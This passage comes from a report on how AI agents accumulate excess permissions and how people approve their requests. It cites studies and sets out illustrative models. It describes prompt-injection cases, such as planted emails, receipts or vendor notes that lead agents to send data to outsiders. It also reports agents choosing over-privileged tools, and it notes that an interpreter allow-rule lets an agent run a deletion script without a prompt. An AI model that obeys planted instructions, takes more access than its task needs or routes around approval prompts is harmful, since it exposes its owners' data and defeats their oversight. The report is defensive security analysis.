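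A hospital could write more detailed roles so that staff need fewer exceptions. The thesis proposes doing this by adapting access to the process of caring for a patient. However, *Explanation-Based Auditing (2011)* points out that hospitals find detailed access policies very difficult to specify and maintain, and suggests improving the audit instead. A typical log entry contains the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing a laboratory report, but not the reason for it. The paper proposes working out the reason automatically from other hospital data, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. Patients could then see why someone had looked at their file, and the compliance office would have fewer complaints to investigate.

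Companies with agents have a similar problem, since their logs may record that an agent used a permission but not why it needed it. An agent will readily give a reason when asked, but Parkinson and colleagues advise against relying on the agent's own explanation when it asks its owner for more access, because an instruction planted by an attacker may control what it writes. They recommend an explanation based on facts that the system issuing the credentials already holds, such as the assigned task and the permissions requested. This avoids both uninformative reasons like those in the hospital's log and detailed, convincing reasons that are false.

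### Why access is easier to add than to remove

Measurements of ordinary software suggest that excess permissions were normal before agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report, which found that the identities it analysed on several cloud platforms used only 1 per cent of their permissions. They also cite Koishybayev and colleagues (2022), who found that 99.8 per cent of the 447,000 GitHub workflows they examined were over-privileged. A workflow is an automated procedure attached to a code repository, such as one that tests each new version of a program.

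Both figures are snapshots, so they can't show how the excess arose. A share as high as 99.8 per cent probably has more to do with default settings than with permission creep. If developers had chosen the permissions for each workflow separately, more of them would presumably have chosen correctly, if only by accident. A broad default can produce as much excess on the first day as years of gradual additions. The cause matters for governance because a company can correct a default once for everybody but has to find accumulated grants one at a time.

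Where permissions do accumulate, it is because people have a reason to request them but not to remove them. An employee who lacks a permission gets an error message, knows what is missing and has work waiting, so they ask for access. The manager who approves the request gets a productive team member. A permission left over from an old project goes unnoticed because it doesn't slow anyone down, so no one asks for its removal.

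An administrator who wants to remove a permission may not know whether some monthly report still depends on it, and the employee who does know has no reason to give up the permission. The administrator will hear at once if the removal breaks something, but nobody will know if it prevents a breach two years later. Leaving the permission in place is therefore sensible for each person involved, although the company as a whole would be safer without it.

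Kirlappos and colleagues found both parts of this pattern in their interviews. Employees who needed access pressed for it, and some borrowed a login when they didn't get it. Removing access depended on someone in the company looking after it, and 19 participants worried that nobody did. One said that five or six people who had left the business or moved elsewhere in it still had a password. Eight participants felt that the company ignored the security concerns they reported.

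Access through a shared password is especially hard to revoke, because shutting out one former colleague means changing the password for every other person and program that uses it. The same applies to a token that several agents share.

Researchers have also paid little attention to removing systems that employees set up themselves. Of the publications Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 27 per cent discussed policies for these systems, but only 3 per cent discussed shutting them down. The review shows why this can be difficult. Often only one or two employees understand the system and have never documented it, while central operations may have come to depend on it. Those employees may have left by the time someone asks whether the company still needs the system.

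### What carries over to AI agents

The reasons people bypass central limits should apply to agents with little change. If the approved route takes weeks, a developer who needs an agent to work today will look for another, and will probably use a personal token. Managers will still approve access for their own teams. Requests to remove access will still be missing, perhaps more often than with staff, because the end of an agent's project doesn't trigger the checks that an employee's departure does. The hospital study also suggests a risk in setting narrow permissions for agents and then letting teams extend them by typing a reason. Agents work faster than clinicians, so the log could become too large to audit much sooner.

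Companies used to get protection from people's habits. A person with access to 50 systems normally opens only the few that the job requires, out of routine, lack of time or fear of being caught. If people use 1 per cent of their permissions, the other 99 per cent matter mainly when someone steals an account or turns against the company. An agent has no such routine, and in tests cited by Parkinson and colleagues, agents often picked a more powerful tool than they needed. A permission that an employee has left unused for years can therefore come into use the day the employee connects an agent.

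This also weakens a common method of removing excess permissions. Cloud companies help customers find permissions that nobody has used for some time, on the assumption that these are probably unnecessary. That assumption is imperfect even for people, since emergency access may go unused for years and still be essential. Agents can also use permissions they don't need. If an agent writes to a database because it has write access, when reading would have been enough, the usage record will make write access look necessary. A reviewer would have to ask whether the agent could have completed the task with less access.

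Agents may, however, make permissions easier to remove in one respect. An employee who loses a permission may resent it or worry about needing it later, but an agent has no such stake unless its instructions or training give it one. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the agent a running cost for every extra permission it holds, so that the agent itself can ask to give up the ones it no longer needs. They have not yet tested whether agents would respond to such costs, and their design withdraws the permissions after a set time in case agents don't.

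## How separate grants add up to more than anyone approved

Teams can each make sensible grants and still leave a company's agents with more authority than anyone would have approved in a single decision. A small model of how this happens covers a team's incentive to make a grant, the number of grants that accumulate, and the chance that grants to one agent form a dangerous combination. Its figures are all illustrative and don't come from any real company.

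### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a team wants to give its agent write access to a customer database. The access is worth *b* a year to the team, but it brings a yearly chance *p* of an incident that costs the company *L*. The team bears only a share *s* of that loss, perhaps through a few weeks of repair work, and other departments bear the rest. A team that weighs only its own gains and losses grants the access when *b* > *s* · *p* · *L*, but the company gains only if *b* > *p* · *L*.

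Suppose *b* is $50,000, *p* is 1 per cent, *L* is $10 million and *s* is 10 per cent. The team's expected cost is $10,000 a year, a fifth of the benefit, while the company's is $100,000, twice the benefit. With the same *p*, *L* and *s*, any grant worth between $10,000 and $100,000 a year is good for the team and bad for the company. The team would have no reason to decline this grant unless it bore more than half of the loss.

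Because incidents are rare, the company may not notice the mistake for years. If 40 teams each make one such grant, the company gains $2 million a year and expects to lose $4 million. But if the incidents are independent, a given year has a 67 per cent chance of passing without one. In such a year, every team sees a benefit and no loss. If the teams conclude from this that *p* is really 0.1 per cent, each team's expected cost falls to $1,000 and less useful grants also start to look worthwhile. Vaughan described the same inference from past success at NASA.

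### How grants accumulate

Teams will keep adding grants as long as they benefit from them, so the total depends on how long each grant lasts. Once the total levels off, it equals the number of new grants per month multiplied by their average lifetime in months. Suppose 40 teams each add two grants a month, or 80 in all. If every grant ends after 90 days, or about three months, the total levels off at about 240. If no grant ever expires, the total keeps growing, reaching 960 after one year and 1,920 after two.

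Expiry achieves much less when teams can renew. If they renew 80 per cent of grants each time, a grant lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 terms on average. That is 15 months, so the total settles at 1,200. Small changes in the renewal rate make a large difference:

| Share of grants renewed each time (illustrative) | Mean lifetime | Active grants once settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 240 |
| 50% | 6 months | 480 |
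| 80% | 15 months | 1,200 |
| 90% | 30 months | 2,400 |

Routine renewal therefore undoes most of what expiry was meant to achieve. Expiry still caps the number of active grants, which would otherwise grow without limit, but the company approaches the cap slowly. If it renewed 80 per cent of grants, it would have about 710 active after a year, compared with 960 if none expired.

With 1,200 active grants, about 400 come up for renewal every month, five times the number of new requests. Spending ten minutes on each renewal would take about 67 hours a month. The obvious way to save time is to approve renewals in bulk, but that raises the renewal rate and adds to the next round of reviews. If the average task needs its grant for one month, only 80 of the 1,200 grants are in use at any time, so most of the review work would concern permissions that are no longer needed.

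Permissions can also pile up within a single task. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, replayed 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps, in which each step needed one new permission. At every step they counted the permissions the agent held but did not need for that step. When the agent received all of the task's permissions at the start, these counts added up to an average of 26 per workflow. Granting each permission only when its step began halved the average to 13.

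The remaining 13 were permissions that the agent still held after it had finished with them, and granting permissions later did not reduce their number. A workflow of *n* such steps produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, so the total grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Four steps give 6, and eight would give 28. Withdrawing each permission at the end of its step brought the count to zero, which the design guaranteed.

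Yu and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, carry out a mail task. After the agent sent its one approved message, it received a planted delivery receipt containing a request to send another to an outsider. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where it had lost that permission. It finished the real task every time. The test covered one task with one weak model, and the researchers had specified in advance which permission each step needed. A company would have to work that out for itself.

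Researchers have paid little attention to that problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them dynamically or let them expire.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some grants do most of their damage in combination, which a simple count of grants misses. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an assistant may follow an attacker's email asking it to forward the owner's password-reset messages. The theft fails if the agent never reads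 the attacker's text, has no access to private data or can't send anything out.

When researchers report such an attack on a finished product, the vendor can usually block the outward channel. Vendors can't do this when users combine tools themselves, and Willison argues that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A single tool may also supply all three ingredients. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone might have written, access private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request.

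Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers actions such as deleting records as well as sending data out. An email assistant could meet the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by having a person check each draft before it goes to a stranger.

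Meta wrote the rule assuming that some planted instructions will always get through, and the evidence supports this. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads hostile text and can change state may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is reasonable, but it means the rule protects a company only if someone has correctly decided which systems are sensitive.

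The model's third part estimates how soon separate grants would give an agent all three properties. It assumes that several teams share the agent and that each grant adds one of the three properties at random. The probability that the agent has all three after *n* grants is then 1 − 3(2/3)^*n* + 3(1/3)^*n*, which is 22 per cent after three grants, 62 per cent after five and 88 per cent after eight.

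The problem gets much worse as grants accumulate. Suppose the company spreads its grants at random over 100 shared agents. With the 240 grants that a strict expiry allows, about 17 of the agents would have all three properties, the combination that the Rule of Two forbids without supervision. With the 1,200 grants that remain under routine renewal, about 95 would.

If an agent with two of the properties is fairly harmless and adding the third brings the 1 per cent risk, nearly all of the expected loss comes from whichever grant completes the set. The team making that grant may not know what other teams have already added. If it judges its grant in isolation, it will put *p* close to zero, so *s* · *p* · *L* will be close to zero even if the team has to pay for the whole loss. Charging teams for incidents is therefore not enough unless they can also see which permissions the agent already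 has.

Approving each grant on its own merits can't solve this. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability by combining their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone. The proof uses a minimal example with three capabilities. It shows that separate checks offer no guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

Removing a permission may also come too late. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information an agent has read stays in its context after the agent loses access to the source. An agent that reads private code, loses that access and then gains a way to publish can still leak the code. They therefore propose counting every property the agent has had since its session began, but this could block legitimate work, such as moving a piece of private code into a public project.

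### How often real additions combine badly

Real grants aren't random, which can raise or lower the estimate. If 60 per cent of grants add untrusted input, 30 per cent sensitive data and only 10 per cent an outward channel, the chance of having all three after five grants falls from 62 to 31 per cent. But if each grant brings two of the properties, as mailbox access might, the chance is 89 per cent after three grants. Teams also choose tools that complement each other, since an agent that can read a customer's complaint is more useful if it can look up the account and reply.

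In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of "skills" from a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. The study used ten forbidden patterns, such as both reading files and sending data over a network. Of the 1,520 skills collected, 651 matched none of the patterns alone. An automated scan of all 211,575 pairs of those 651 skills flagged 22 per cent as forbidden combinations.

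A human audit of 200 cases implied that only about 18 per cent of the flagged matches were real risks. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4 per cent of all pairs were risky, though this figure depends on an assumption about pairs that matched several patterns at once. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so at that rate an agent with ten of these skills, chosen at random, would have nearly two risky pairs on average, even though each skill had passed inspection.

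An agent with a dangerous combination of grants may still not use it. Wang and colleagues asked models directly to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Across six models from other companies, compliance was no higher with a dangerous pair of skills installed than with an unrelated pair, and it was highest with no skills. The chance of a loss therefore depends on the model as well as the grants, and can change when the company switches models.

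### Reach through other agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses the authority agents gain through one another. One agent may influence what another does by writing to a queue that the other reads. Or an agent may lack access to sensitive data but have the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

Parisel represents this as a network. A link runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Only links that span a large enough distance within the company count. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2*D*+1) multiplied by a sensitivity factor of 1 to 2, where *D* is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both. Before applying the sensitivity factor, two resources in different teams of one department might be 1/32 apart, and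 two in different departments of one division might be 1/8 apart.

An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links. A company achieves least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has authorized every link, and the links do not let agents undermine an approval or combine areas that policy keeps separate.

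In one of Parisel's invented examples, a finance agent writes evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release what the finance agent has requested. The finance agent's own actions span a distance of 0.05, or 0.22 with the second agent's included, both well below the limit of 0.5. Parisel's test still flags the pair, because the agent that wants the approval can influence the agent that gives it.

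A team can extend the reach of another team's agent by granting a permission to its own. When a team lets its agent read a shared queue, every agent that writes to that queue may gain influence over the team's agent, even though the writing agents' permissions haven't changed. With 40 agents, there are 1,560 directed pairs to check, and no single team can check them all.

The theory probably flags too much. It treats every communication channel as running both ways, and it assumes an agent can do everything a reachable agent may do, although influencing an agent is seldom the same as controlling it. It is also too lenient in one way, because it assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it. Parisel leaves out time and delays in revocation, so the theory can't show how reach grows from month to month. It is most useful for finding arrangements that someone should look at. *Intelligent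 AI Delegation* (2026) takes a similar view of the overall problem and recommends writing permission rules as code, so that an organization can verify the combined effect of many grants before deploying agents.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is local knowledge. The team usually knows better than anyone else what a permission is worth and whether a narrower one would do, while a central reviewer has to guess. The model treats *b* as known, so it leaves out what a company loses when a reviewer guesses wrong or takes six weeks to decide.

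Central reviewers' incentives are skewed in the opposite direction. Suppose a security department bears half of any loss but gets only a tenth of the benefit. It will approve a grant only if 0.1 · *b* > 0.5 · *p* · *L*, so with the earlier values, *b* must exceed $500,000. It would refuse a grant worth $300,000 a year, although the company's expected loss is only $100,000. Teams' incentives explain why they grant too much, but a central body wouldn't necessarily decide better.

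The accumulation model gives every grant equal weight, although one administrator role can matter more than hundreds of read permissions. It also leaves out grants that end for other reasons, such as a token that GitHub deletes after a year without use. If 5 per cent of grants disappeared like this each month, the total would settle at 1,600 even without expiry dates. If a company made approval harder, its count might fall only because employees had switched to personal tokens that the company doesn't record.

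The values of *p* and *L* are the least certain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for threats that build up across sessions. A company can count its grants and measure its renewal rate from its records, but has no comparable way to measure how much the next grant raises the chance of a loss.

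## Experiments on how people approve what agents ask to do

A local grant usually begins when one person approves one request. Companies can rarely tell afterwards whether the approval was right, but researchers can count mistakes in an experiment because they decide in advance which requests are dangerous or unnecessary. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, people approved many requests they should have refused, although the share varied widely by setting.

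### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study of 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review actions, and that model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

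Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The most likely reason is habituation, since someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who approved requests quickly from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

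The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. A person who reviewed every command alongside the check would therefore have added almost nothing. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands might read them more carefully, but the study did not test this.

The setting was artificial, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose production database is at stake would presumably read more closely. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review.

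Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It did not report how many safe commands the testers or the check blocked in this experiment. Without that number, the 89 per cent is hard to interpret, because a check that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The low human figure is more convincing, since the sample was large and the conclusion would change only if the testers were several times more careful in real work.

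### A game in which players expected threats

In a browser game by Alex Wauters, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters reported the results of about 409,000 decisions over 40,000 runs in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), on scalex.dev. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7 per cent approved everything. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

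This is weak evidence about workplaces, despite the large numbers. The players chose to take part, many of them probably after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Nothing suggests that they were typical of people who supervise agents, and some may have played many times. The time limit probably made them miss more threats than they would at work. But they knew that threats were coming, and about 34 per cent of the commands they saw were threats, whereas a developer may go for months without seeing one. These distortions work in opposite directions, so the one-third figure can't be adjusted to give an estimate for real use.

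The differences between commands are more useful, because players faced all of them under the same conditions. They missed 12 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes a whole disk, but 35 per cent of those that overstepped the task's scope, for example by reading a file of cloud credentials. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Almost 65 per cent approved it, although the log above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. By contrast, 45 per cent blocked a routine command that clears old build files but begins like a destructive one. Players seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked.

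### What the person can see

Reading an approval prompt more carefully would not always help, because the prompt may leave out the information that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

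Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
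| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this, with 20 people per interface. The adjusted difference from the full log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With each of the fuller interfaces, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps.

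More informative prompts also took longer. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the short descriptions and 55 minutes on the consequence view. If people will put only limited effort into security, as Beautement, Sasse and Wonham argued from their interviews, many would stop reading the longer prompts. The volunteers had only 12 prompts to read, and half were malicious, so they had good reason to stay alert.

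### Rules that postpone the decision

If people tire of prompts, one remedy is to let them decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 overreached, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

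Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the 44 people in that group. In the third, 35 people first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

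The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent in the group that judged every action. After adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The rule writers also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

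Few of the failures came from careless "allow" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, a person had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically. When the rule-writers saw a prompt for an overreaching action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that judged everything. For reading private messages, the rates were 74 and 35 per cent.

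Selection could explain some of that difference. The "never" rules had already stopped 31 actions, and the people who wrote them might well have refused at a prompt too, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain the 20-point gap in overall blocking, which includes the actions that "never" stopped. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that anything still reaching them was reasonable. Yan did not ask participants why they approved, so we can't tell from this study.

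Participants often stated a preference without committing to a decision. Someone who chooses "ask me before spending money" has said they want to be consulted but has not decided about the lounge pass. Only "allow" or "never" settles a later case, and participants used those for fewer than one rule in five. They also approved some actions that, before the task, they had said an assistant should never take. Overreaching actions of this kind came up in 56 prompts, and participants approved 24 of them.

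Choosing "ask" was often sensible. Participants had only four broad categories, and a rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. A narrower rule, such as allowing up to $40 for transport, would have been easier to commit to. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, and the breadth of the category doesn't explain that choice. Every action in it was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Participants couldn't know in advance what would come up that day, and a team writing rules for a new agent has the same problem.

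Company policy often takes the same form. A rule that agents need human approval before they change a production system is an "ask" rule for the whole organization. It restricts agents only as far as the people who answer the prompts are willing to refuse, and those people may be on the team that wants the change. If they approve nearly everything, the rule has little effect even though nobody has broken it.

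Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes on the study, with no real money or messages at risk. The group of rule-writers was not fully randomized, because recruitment continued for that group alone after the first 100 submissions. In the original randomized sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the difference from action-by-action approval was larger, at 25.0 points. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the later recruits, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

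Participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one with the weakest protection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the output. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially. A company will probably learn little about how much control its employees have over their agents by asking them whether they feel in control.

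### Sharing data the task doesn't need

An approval can also cover future requests, which makes a single misjudgment last. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant and analysed the answers of 203. In each scenario, the assistant proposed sharing certain data with a tool, and participants could agree or refuse, either permanently or only for that occasion. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task did not need.

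People's willingness to share data depended mostly on the subject and the kind of data. They chose "always share" for 56 per cent of requests about entertainment and 22 per cent of those about finance. Even within travel planning, people who would let an assistant read their calendar were more reluctant about a cloud drive, where the scenario involved passport scans. Older participants gave fewer permanent permissions, while people who knew AI well or used it often shared more. The last finding is only a correlation, but it matters for companies because the most experienced users of agents are often the ones who set them up.

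Ninety-seven per cent of participants shared something unnecessary at least once. They did so most often when the data seemed harmless and its purpose was unclear. For example, they unnecessarily shared the name of a workspace in Slack, a messaging service for companies, in 89 per cent of cases. They were much more careful with Social Security numbers, which they withheld 46 per cent of the time even when the task required them. People thus seem better at judging how sensitive data is than whether a task needs it, but least privilege depends on judging what the task needs.

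When participants wrongly thought data was necessary, they shared it 78 per cent of the time and chose "always" in 30 per cent of cases. Correcting that mistake would have solved only part of the problem, because they also shared data in more than a third of the cases where they recognized it as unnecessary.

The researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand and attached a warning to every permission question, which should have made them more cautious than usual. But the data and the assistant were imaginary, so sharing had no real consequences. Participants were also deciding about personal information, whereas an employee who lets an agent read customer records is deciding about other people's data. The employee may be more careful because of company rules, or less careful because the harm falls on someone else.

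Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a model that predicted people's permanent choices with 85 per cent accuracy. Such a model could spare users many prompts, but it learns what they tend to allow, including the unnecessary sharing. To make better choices than those users, it would need separate information about what each task requires.

### When the agent picks the more powerful tool

People can only answer the requests an agent makes, so the agent's choice of tools matters too. The test of 11 models that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cited comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 544 simulated scenarios, an agent had six tools that could each complete the task. Three had ordinary privileges, and the other three had broader access, affected more than the task required or bypassed a safeguard. For instance, an agent could change an employee's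 manager by submitting the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the staff database.

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents used a high-privilege tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones available. Six models had rates above 30 per cent, and the highest was 65 per cent, for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10 per cent. Training two small models to refuse harmful requests sharply reduced their harmful behavior but did not reliably reduce their use of excessive privileges, which fell from 69 to 63 per cent in one model and rose from 50 to 61 per cent in the other.

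The ordinary tools were set to fail on the first attempt with a temporary error, which accounts for much of the result, at least for the small Qwen models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* With the errors, Qwen3-8B turned to a high-privilege tool too early in 57 per cent of scenarios. When every tool worked the first time, it used one in only 8 per cent. They ran the error-free version on just three small models, so the larger ones may behave differently.

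In another respect the figures are too low, because the original measure stops counting once an agent has tried each ordinary tool once. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 turned to a high-privilege tool too early in 18 per cent of scenarios but used one at some point in 87 per cent. A second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked every time.

Showing agents how much privilege each tool carried mostly delayed their use of excessive privileges. With these labels and an instruction to prefer the least privilege, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51 per cent of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 19 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so it rarely used excessive privileges but finished only 20 per cent of the tasks. A user who receives such a report may well give the agent more access than the task needs.

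Both studies used invented tools and interactions of at most five turns. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 56 per cent in the original study but 13 per cent in the rerun. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular deployment. *FORTIS* (2026), a second benchmark, also found the tendency across model families. One common cause was a request that covered several items. Models responded by choosing a tool with access across many resources when they could have used a narrow tool several times.

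These findings make the results on human approval more worrying. If agents ask for more power mainly after an error, people will see the request when their work has stalled and approving looks like the quickest way to restart it. In the approval studies, the dangerous requests came up during work that was otherwise going normally, so the studies may have missed the moments when people are most inclined to say yes.

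### Months of work with colleagues and deadlines

In all of these experiments, participants decided alone, in sessions that took minutes or at most hours, about work that wasn't theirs. Most of their approvals covered a single action, and nobody faced the consequences of a permission they had granted six months earlier. The experiments can therefore help explain why someone grants one unnecessary permission, but they can't show how permissions build up.

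Colleagues could change the results in either direction. A developer who knows that a teammate will see an approval might read the prompt more carefully or assume that the teammate will catch any problem. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found that employees often take their idea of security from the people around them, so one person's habit of clicking "allow" or of refusing could become a team's normal practice.

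The experiments also lack deadlines. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task were among the factors that affected how closely they examined an agent's requests. Trust also takes time to develop, and an 11-minute experiment can't show what happens to it after three months without an incident. Under Vaughan's theory, that is the period when earlier approvals would become precedents.

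Parkinson and colleagues suggest an experiment in their proposal for agents with adjustable permissions. Some owners of agents would receive a separate prompt for each request, and others would receive batches of requests with explanations drawn from trusted records. The researchers would include malicious requests and measure how often owners approved them and how long they took to decide. Owners would also review proposals to enlarge an agent's permanent permissions over time. Nobody has yet run this study, with single owners or with teams.

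## What usage records and company surveys show about agent permissions

Usage records cover the months of real work that the experiments on approval left out. Anthropic has published totals for Claude Code on how often users approve requests, save allow-rules and turn off the approval prompts. Evidence about whole companies comes mainly from surveys, many of which security vendors paid for. The usage records and the surveys sometimes give different results.

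### How often users say yes

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from spring 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. It doesn't explain how it counted either time. The increase could reflect less careful users, a model that makes fewer bad requests, or a different sample.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because most requests are probably for routine commands, such as running a project's tests. If only one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, which is more than real users did. The rate also doesn't show whether the 3 per cent of requests that users refused were the ones that deserved refusal.

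Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That is only partly convincing, because a plan contains many choices a user may dislike for reasons unrelated to safety. A user asked to approve a single command has usually already agreed to the task it belongs to, so refusal rates would probably differ even if people read plans and commands with equal care. The experiment in which most of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command is better evidence of careless approval.

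A company could learn more from its own records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or refuse a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also recommends habituation tests, in which reviewers receive wrong but harmless proposals that the system blocks before they take effect.

### Why "allow python" allows almost anything

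The approval rate excludes commands that did not trigger a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five per cent had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had one that allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. If these are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, about 97 per cent of users with an allow-rule had one broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

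An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" places no limit on what the code does. If a developer allows Python but still wants a prompt before the agent uses the shell command that deletes files, the agent can delete the same files without a prompt by running a three-line Python script. Python code can also read stored passwords, send data to an outside server or start other programs. The only remaining limits are those of the developer's account and any isolation around the agent.

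Anthropic puts rules for a package manager's "run" command in the same category. The command runs a script stored in the project, and an agent that can edit the project can change the script before running it.

Many people who wrote a broad rule may only have wanted to stop approving the same test script twenty times a day. A rule for that script alone would have been enough, but the next script would have needed another. Developers who choose a broad access token save effort in the same way.

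The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace everyone would have one within a year, so the growth will have to slow. A rule stays in the settings until someone deletes it, so the share can rise even if people write new rules no more often than before. The growth therefore doesn't prove that users were becoming more permissive. Anthropic doesn't report how many rules users delete.

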